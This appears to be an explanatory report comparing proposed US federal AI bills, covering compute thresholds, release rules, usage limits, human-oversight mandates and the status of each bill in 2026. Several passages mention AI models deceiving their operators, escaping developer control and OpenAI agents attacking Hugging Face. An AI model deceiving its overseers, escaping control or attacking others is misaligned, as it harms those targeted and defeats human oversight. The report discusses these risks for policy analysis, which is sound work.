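# Types of federal AI legislation: release prohibitions, training limits, usage restrictions and human-oversight mandates compared

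## How AI models are built and released, and where a federal law can act

Federal AI legislation in the United States still consists mostly of proposals, and no comprehensive federal statute governs frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Some bills would prohibit the release of a model to the public, and others would prohibit a company from building it. Others would allow the model but forbid particular uses of it, or require that a person stay in charge of what it does. Because these bills apply at different stages of a model's development and use, a mild bill of one kind can prevent a harm that a severe bill of another kind would not.

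### One model, from chips to decisions

A developer building a new frontier model first needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and a data center to hold them, which may draw as much electricity as a city. Training starts with a network of numbers set more or less at random. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, measures how wrong each prediction is, and has the chips adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After weeks or months of this, the model is useful. The adjusted numbers are the model weights, which the Washington research institute CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, describes as parameters that scale the signals passing through the network and so determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

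More training follows, in which the developer tunes the model on examples of good behavior and rewards it for solving tasks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, counts the later rounds along with the first toward training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. (Most of the bills use training compute to decide which models they cover.)

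A *training limit*, the earliest of the four instruments to act, stops or caps the building of a model based on its capabilities or the computing power used. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would set a limit based on capabilities. It would bar anyone from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause other advanced development until a new regulator had rules in place. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would act a step earlier, on AI data centers. It would halt their construction and upgrading until Congress passed laws on several subjects, including federal review of AI products before release, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

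Once a model is built, its developer tests whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it can deceive the people running it. Outsiders also do some of this testing. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before public release. No federal statute requires companies to sign these agreements.

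The developer then uses the model internally to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Outsiders rarely see this stage, which can last for months before any customer uses the model, and rules about release do not cover it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines "deploy" as providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. The FRONTIER Act similarly defines it as making the model available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. California's frontier safety law, in the copy that Counsel Stack publishes, also refers to third parties. Under all three definitions, a developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself has not deployed it.

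The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act evidently saw the gap, since other parts of their bill cover it. A large developer would have to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it decides whether to use a model internally. And the Secretary of Commerce could suspend development or internal use, as well as deployment, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. (Catastrophic risk, in that bill, means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by listed routes such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.)

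The next stage is release, which takes two forms. Most American developers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. They can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. A developer can instead publish the weights, which lets anyone download the model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall those copies. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

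A *release prohibition* forbids releasing a model, either outright or until a condition is met. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for example, would prohibit anyone from deploying a covered system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill requires only participation and sets no score that a model must reach, so a developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still release the model. A release prohibition also does not stop a thief from copying the weights before release. The FRONTIER Act addresses that danger separately, through cybersecurity and incident reporting.

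After release, the model is in the hands of customers. A *usage restriction* prohibits using AI for a named purpose, however the model was built. For instance, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit people from distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. The prohibition would apply whichever AI model they used.

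In the last stage, somebody uses the model's output to make a decision, such as denying a claim or firing a worker. A *human-oversight mandate* puts a person in a position to overrule the system, by requiring that a person make or approve a decision or be able to stop the system. The Protecting Patients From Automated Denials Act would require human approval. According to Steptoe's summary, a Medicare Advantage plan (private insurance within the federal program for older Americans) could not rely on an AI output to refuse advance approval of a treatment unless a qualified physician reviewed the refusal and attested to having used independent medical judgment. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down. It would therefore act while the system is running, well before anyone has a particular decision to approve.

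### Four questions for every instrument

Which act a rule regulates helps explain what people like and dislike about it. Building a model, releasing it, using it and making decisions with it are separate acts, often carried out by different parties. A hospital can comply with a rule on decisions, but it has no say over how a developer trained its model.

The trigger for a rule may be the amount of computing power, something the model can do, the customer's intended purpose, or an event such as a loss of control. Triggers that are easy to measure tend to be poor measures of danger. Computing power is easy to check because it is in the developer's records. The capability to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", one of the triggers in the Sanders-Casar summary, is much closer to what people fear but much harder to prove at a hearing.

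A third question is whether a developer needs permission before it acts or may act until the government intervenes. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires permission first, at least formally, since a developer must join the program before it may release a model. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, the developer may proceed unless the Secretary steps in. If the agency is slow or understaffed, requiring permission first keeps harmless models off the market for longer, while relying on intervention leaves dangerous ones running for longer.

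Finally, these laws differ in what the enforcer must know, and when. A deceptive campaign video is public, so an investigation can start from the video itself, though the video may not prove intent. The release of a model is also public. Training happens in private, before there is any product to examine, so an agency enforcing a training limit needs some way to learn what the chips in a data center are doing. Under an oversight mandate, an auditor can quickly confirm that a physician signed the form but may never find out whether the physician read the file.

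### The law in December 2026

The states have moved first. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as S.B. 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and CSIS, in an analysis running through June 2026, lists Illinois S.B. 315 as recently approved. All three are light-touch laws that require a developer to write a safety framework, assess its models for severe harms, take steps against those harms and publish the framework, with redactions if needed. Illinois also requires outside evaluation, which legislators in California and New York considered but dropped. In the terms used above, these are mainly disclosure laws, and they mostly let the developer decide whether to train or release a model.

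President Trump responded with an executive order on December 11, 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set as policy a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directed federal agencies to act against state laws that conflict with it. The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of those it considered onerous. States with listed laws lose eligibility for part of their federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether federal rules could override some state requirements.

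None of this repeals a state law. A president can direct federal agencies, but displacing a state statute takes a valid federal law or regulation, or a court ruling that the state has overstepped. The order therefore also called for a legislative recommendation to Congress, which the White House released in March 2026. The preemption the order recommends would exempt state laws on child safety, on AI data centers (apart from general permitting reform) and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Frontier safety laws are not among the named exemptions. They may be especially exposed because they mostly require disclosure, and the order singles out state laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment. Courts would have to decide whether these disclosure requirements do violate it.

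The federal government can restrict access to AI models even without an AI statute. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, it used an export control directive to block non-U.S. citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. By contrast, a June executive order on testing before release set up only a voluntary arrangement.

### Drafts, bills and laws

News reports often confuse discussion drafts, introduced bills and enacted laws. A discussion draft is a text that members of Congress circulate for comment. It has no bill number or legal standing, and Congress can't vote on it. An introduced bill has a number, and the chamber's leadership has sent it to one or more committees, where most bills stay. A bill becomes law if the House and Senate pass it in identical form and the president signs it or lets it take effect unsigned, or if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto.

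Obernolte and Trahan have produced both a discussion draft and an introduced bill. In June 2026 they released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its first page is marked "discussion draft" and leaves the bill number, purpose and committee blank. Seven weeks later they introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026), it was introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925 and referred to two House committees.

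The table gives the status of the main measures. Undated entries show the status Steptoe recorded on August 3, 2026. The date for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the date of its sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

| Measure | Kind of rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Disclosure and outside audits | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
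| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure and outside audits, with emergency orders | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Release prohibition | Introduced September 29, 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training limit, also covering release | Announced September 3, 2026 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Training limit, through data centers | Introduced in the Senate March 25, 2026 |
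| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213, H.R. 5272) | Usage restriction | Introduced |
| GUARD Act (S. 3062, H.R. 8623) | Closest to a usage restriction: age checks for chatbots | Introduced |
| DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837, H.R. 3562) | Usage restriction: lawsuits over sexual deepfakes | Passed the Senate January 13, 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Usage restriction: sexual images published without consent | Law since May 19, 2025 |
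| Protecting Patients From Automated Denials Act (H.R. 9734) | Human-oversight mandate | Introduced |
| No Robot Bosses Act (S. 4833) | Human-oversight mandate, for employers | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Human-oversight mandate: ability to shut down | Introduced |

The only law in the table and the only bill that has passed a chamber are both usage restrictions. Both concern sexual images of real people, where the victim is identifiable and hardly anyone defends the conduct. Congress has enacted nothing comparable for the stages before a model is used.

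Any pending bill in the table will lapse if it is not enacted before the 119th Congress ends its two-year term on January 3, 2027. Sponsors would then have to introduce a new bill with a new number. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) lapsed this way in the previous Congress. In September 2026, after OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, ten House members of both parties urged House leaders to act immediately. In a letter published in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they told the leaders that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills.

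Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which will give them subpoena power in the next Congress, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Trahan plans to pursue legislation requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Senate Democrats have not yet agreed on the fastest way to set guardrails, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

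Trump remains president, however, and has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Overriding a veto would take many Republican votes. A more likely route may be to attach AI provisions to one of the routine bills Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try this. He also thought a crisis might build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and said the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate".

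## Deciding which models and companies a law covers

A law against deceptive campaign videos can apply to everyone because most people never make one, but laws on building or releasing AI models need a narrower scope. Universities, hobbyists and thousands of companies train models. Nearly all of those models are harmless, and an agency that had to examine each one could not get to the few that might cause harm. The bills therefore define which models and developers they cover by the computing power used in training, the company's revenue or spending, or what the model can do in tests.

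Testing a model's capabilities is the most direct way to judge its danger, but the model has to be built first, and until then the developer may not know whether the law applies. A reassuring result is also weak evidence of safety, since a better prompt or a new tool may bring out an ability that the testers missed. The Sanders-Casar bill relies on a list of "precursor" capabilities despite these drawbacks. Most of the other bills select models by computing power and consider capability afterward, if at all. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would set its own risk thresholds and use them to assess whether each covered model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. This assessment would not apply to models below the computing threshold.

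### Where the 10^26 line came from

The usual threshold is 10^26 operations used in training. It entered federal policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required developers to report their training runs, security measures and safety-test results to the government. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the rule applied to any model above this threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

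No publicly known model had reached the higher threshold at the time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but legislators kept using the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws use it. Hawley and Blumenthal also put it in their Senate bill.

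The Great American AI Act draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that also appears in Biden's order. Floating-point numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation, and covering both kinds of arithmetic keeps a developer from escaping the law by switching from one to the other. The FRONTIER Act kept the same threshold and wording. Both texts limit "foundation model" to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and neither sets a separate threshold for biological models. A specialized model for designing viruses would therefore probably fall outside both, however much computing power its developer used.

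Obernolte and Trahan changed one detail between the draft and the FRONTIER Act. The draft counts later training that a developer applies to its own model, while the Act counts later training applied to "a preceding foundation model". If the original training run counts toward the new version's total, a startup that spends a few thousand dollars tuning someone else's published weights might become the developer of a new frontier model. The Act covers any entity that "has trained" a frontier model, and it's unclear whether finishing another company's training is enough. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is clearer because its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system.

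### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or piece of a word. Predicting one token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as many, adding 4 more per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those *active* parameters.

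Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 (400 billion) active parameters on 3 × 10^13 (30 trillion) tokens. The first training run takes 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards the model for solving tasks, which raises the total to 1.02 × 10^26. Both House texts count reinforcement learning, so the model is now a frontier model.

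The model exceeds the threshold by only 2%, however, and the total is open to dispute. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts for grading, and only part of it into adjusting the weights. The FRONTIER Act counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems to include both. But if a developer could persuade the regulator to exclude a tenth of the reinforcement learning computing, the total would drop to 9.9 × 10^25 and the model would no longer be covered. A developer could also stop training at that total and lose very little performance.

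An outsider can check the total from the hardware. Suppose a data center has 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, or 2 × 10^19 together. The first run would take about six weeks and the reinforcement learning another two and a half. A developer that reported half the total would have to explain how it used the chips for the other four weeks or so.

### Adding money to the test

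The 10^26 threshold applies equally to a trillion-dollar company and a university consortium, so some bills add a financial test. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also uses a financial test for models. It would cover systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing.

| Measure | Model | Company | Changing the line |
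|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year; over $500 million to count as "large" | CAISI's director makes yearly recommendations from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | No financial test | Commerce may raise it |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | Same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | Commerce may raise it |
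| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | Same | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | Commerce may raise it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Over 10^26 operations | No financial test | Energy Department proposes; Congress must enact |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing power | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year, with access for third parties | Homeland Security updates it yearly |

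The draft's $50 million revenue floor left a gap: a company could raise billions, train a model far above the line and have no obligations under the bill, as long as it sold very little. Safe Superintelligence may be one such company. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product, though whether it has trained a model above 10^26 is not public. The state laws avoid this gap because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, they apply a revenue test only to large developers.

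The FRONTIER Act closed the gap by removing the financial test from its lowest tier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a frontier developer as "any entity" in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, such a model. The act would therefore cover a company with no customers as soon as it started a large enough training run.

The repair doesn't apply to the upper tiers, which carry the heavier duties. A developer must meet both financial tests to enter them. A laboratory that spent $12 billion in three years and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with far smaller developers that had just crossed the computing threshold. Requiring developers to meet only one of the tests would fix this, but it would also bring in profitable companies that do little AI development. Using spending alone might be simpler, since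 an expensive project's risk doesn't depend on whether it has customers.

Companies can postpone revenue more easily than they can hide spending, and the drafters seem to have considered evasion. The bill counts money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, whether a company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. Someone must still decide how much of a shared data center's cost counts as development and how much as serving customers.

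The bill also counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, so that a rich parent company can't avoid coverage by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But it defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly. The sponsors can't have intended this. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the ordinary wording, which also covers direct control.

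Lieu's bill also has a timing problem, because the $500 million in revenue must come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular system, a model released in March would have no revenue from the year before and could go uncovered until the following January. If it means all of a company's covered systems together, the large developers would be covered from the first day. The bill also exempts an entity that offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

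A cost test also shifts as cloud prices change. If the chips in the earlier example rent for $2 an hour each, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, exactly the amount used in the first training run. With reinforcement learning, the model costs about $142 million and the bill covers it. If the rental price halves, the same work costs $71 million and the bill no longer applies. This helps startups, which would otherwise cross a fixed compute threshold as computing got cheaper, but it also exempts a model just as capable as the one covered at the old price.

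### How well computing power tracks danger

The main argument for using computing power is convenience. A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of data in advance, so it knows whether the law will apply before training ends, and usually before it starts. Nobody has to settle which abilities are dangerous first. At the prices above, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so a threshold at that level would exclude nearly every small firm. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised it for focusing on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

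There is also some reason to expect models trained with more computing power to be more dangerous. When developers keep their methods fixed and use more computing power, models get better at predicting text and, less evenly, at most other things. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defended the measure as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but advised against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Sara Hooker was more skeptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast.

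The relationship between computing power and capability changes partly because developers improve their methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, a developer could match today's 10^26 model in two years with one-eighth of the computing power, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. Across the range, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 3 to 28, so even the slowest rate would bring the model well under a 10^26 threshold in that time. The study measured text prediction, however, and the ability to help with a biological weapon may not follow the same curve.

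Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, can get there sooner. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using a large reasoning model to produce about 800,000 training examples for smaller ones. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47%. The large model was itself well below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. By the rule of thumb, its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens come to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations in the first training run, a thirtieth of the threshold.

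Neither House text adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total. The FRONTIER Act's company tiers don't help much either, because a developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. Even the largest company could distill a dangerous model into one trained with 10^25 operations, and its framework would not have to cover the smaller model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. As a broader solution, Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposed selecting companies, largely by their AI research spending, and regulating their conduct as a whole.

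A developer can also make a model more capable after training. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems on a mathematics competition with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. All three results used the same weights, and therefore the same training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023), compared such additions, including tools and better prompting, with more training. Most gave gains worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the tasks they helped with, and some more than twentyfold. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would perform those tasks like one at the 10^26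 threshold.

These results weaken the filter defense more than they first seem to, because all three effects cause the filter to miss dangerous models. Flagging many harmless models for closer inspection may do little harm, but a dangerous model that the filter misses gets no inspection. The 10^26 threshold is still useful for finding the companies likely to build something new and unfamiliar, because the first model to reach a new level of ability has usually needed a great deal of computing power. It is much less useful for predicting who will have that ability two years later.

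### A line that the regulator can only raise

How a law should update its threshold depends on which of those purposes the threshold serves. A threshold meant to track the leading companies should rise as everyone uses more computing power, or the law will eventually cover ordinary companies doing routine work. One meant to catch every model that could help kill fifty people should fall as efficiency improves.

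The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. (The provision cites lettered subsections of the definitions, which the bill actually numbers. A court could work out the meaning, but the sponsors should fix it.)

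The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though the criteria for setting it may call for a lower one. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, taking into account gains in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Algorithmic gains are the main reason to lower the threshold. If an evaluation in 2028 found that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could record the finding and decline to raise the threshold, but bringing those models under the law would take an act of Congress. So would reversing an unnecessary increase. And since every tier starts from the definition of a frontier model, raising the threshold could exempt even a very large company from all the tiers if all its models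 fell below the new level.

Still, the fear behind the restriction is reasonable, because an agency that can lower a threshold can extend its authority over companies that Congress never meant to regulate, and a startup can't plan around a number that may drop next year. David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump chose as White House AI adviser, made a similar complaint about a different draft in October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks, who attributes it to Anthropic, said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the prices used above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, so Sacks has a point about that number. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would eventually cover such startups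 too. That is a good reason to let the regulator raise the threshold, but it doesn't justify forbidding the regulator to lower it.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose any new definition, whether it raised or lowered the computing threshold or used a different measure, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This would protect developers from sudden changes but would probably be too slow in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security update its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the models' capabilities, how developers make the weights available, and the burden on small businesses, and could make the definitions broader or narrower.

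A compromise would let the regulator lower the computing threshold after publishing evidence that a model below it has a dangerous capability, while keeping a spending floor to protect small companies. The sponsors may still revise the provision. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

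## Prohibiting release or requiring approval first

Federal proposals to control the release of AI models covered by a law take four forms. Under *approval before release*, the developer applies to the government and waits for a yes. In the same way, a company can't sell a new drug in the United States while the Food and Drug Administration is still reviewing the application. A *participation rule* bars release only by developers that refuse to cooperate with government testing. A *blocking power* leaves developers free to release a model unless an official orders them not to. Under *mandatory testing without a veto*, government experts must examine the model first, but the developer can release it whatever they find.

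If the agency is too overwhelmed to act, a model that needs approval stays off the market, whereas under the other designs the developer can usually go ahead. This difference is the quickest way to tell the designs apart.

### The 2024 review-office bill

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate bill S. 5616) looks at first like a licensing law. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it two weeks before that Congress ended, with two Democrats, a Republican and an independent as cosponsors. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which would have designed a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

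The test would measure a model against a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without the model. A model that can explain why an experiment failed may add much more to that ability than one that only repeats a textbook. The developer would run the test itself, notify the office in writing and submit the results. The Under Secretary in charge could then decide whether to review the model, and would have to finish any review within 90 days of accepting the notice. Under the bill, the Under Secretary "may prohibit" deployment if a review finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks.

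The bill does not expressly forbid release during those 90 days. The penalties for unlawful deployment apply to a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, so a developer could apparently give notice and release the model the next day. The Commerce Secretary could probably have created a waiting period by requiring notice 95 days before release, because the bill allows regulations on the timing of developers' duties. Without such a rule, the Under Secretary can prohibit a model, but developers do not need approval before releasing one.

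The definition of a covered model has a stranger flaw. Besides passing the 10^26 threshold, the model must be one that "is accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, that leaves out the unreleased models that the office was supposed to review. A court would probably read the phrase more generously, but a developer facing prison would certainly raise it. (Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carried up to 10 years. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.)

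A developer denied approval would get an explanation and could ask for a second review, which the office would have to prioritize and finish within 90 days. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary, who would have another 90 days to decide. Using every step would take about nine months. The bill also barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk, so the office could not have required a test of whether a model deceives the people running it.

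### Release for developers that cooperate

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, covers more risks but gives the government less power over the outcome, since it only requires developers to take part in the Energy Department's testing program. Developers must give the Secretary whatever is needed to run the program, which may include the underlying code, the training data, the model weights, the software that runs the model and details of its training and design. A developer that refuses would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year.

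The Department would run classified tests, using attacks at least as strong as those people use in practice to get past a model's safeguards. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish that report, so customers might never learn that government testers had serious concerns about a model on sale.

The bill does not define its key term, "participate," and sets no deadline for the Department to finish a test. If the Department has a backlog, a developer that has supplied everything requested can presumably release its model untested. But a Secretary who wanted to hold a model back could keep asking for more material, and the developer's only defense would be that the latest request wasn't "necessary" for the program. The bill would also give the Department 90 days to set up the program without delaying the ban on deployment, so for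 up to three months developers might have no program to join and no lawful way to release a covered model.

The sponsors of S. 2938 present the program as a way to gather evidence. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Under the bill, the government would therefore study approval before release while requiring participation in the program.

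### The Senate talks on a power to block

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that three senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would let the government block the release of certain AI models it considered unsafe. The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would place them under a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

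Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story from a few days later, describes a version that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

A duty of care applies all the time and lets a developer choose its own precautions, but whoever enforces it may have to wait until something has gone wrong. A power to block a release can be used before any harm occurs, but the official who uses it needs some standard for "unsafe". The negotiators also had to decide what role the courts would play. If the government has to ask a judge for an order, the company can sell the model while the case is argued, whereas if the government issues the order and the company sues, the model stays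 off the market, perhaps for so long that winning is worth little. Rozen's account of companies challenging a decision suggests the second arrangement, but it also shows that the senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

They also disagreed about the testing. Cruz said the aim was to address biological and nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wanted to cover cyberattacks and have experts at the national laboratories test the models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, identified who would test the models as the main fight, and noted on September 14 that the negotiators had not published any text.

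The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cantwell then released her own framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. President Trump had meanwhile told reporters that existing powers were adequate, which Ya Libnan took as a sign that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules.

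### Testing that leaves the decision to the developer

OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework in early June 2026. Khan (2026) reviewed it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The proposal would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, before public release. CAISI could recommend precautions but could not approve or block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

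Khan argues that an evaluator who can't withhold permission isn't really a gate, and calls the result "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) Khan thinks disclosure beforehand and liability afterward could work for ordinary harms, but neither undoes a catastrophe. The deadline troubles Khan more. Permission would be automatic if CAISI missed it, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. One alternative would be to give CAISI a limited extension when it runs late.

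Ignoring a published warning would still be expensive for a developer. Suppose CAISI reported that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. The developer could lawfully release it anyway, but its insurers, its customers and the lawyers for anyone who later got hurt would read the report. That pressure depends on the report being published, which S. 2938 doesn't require.

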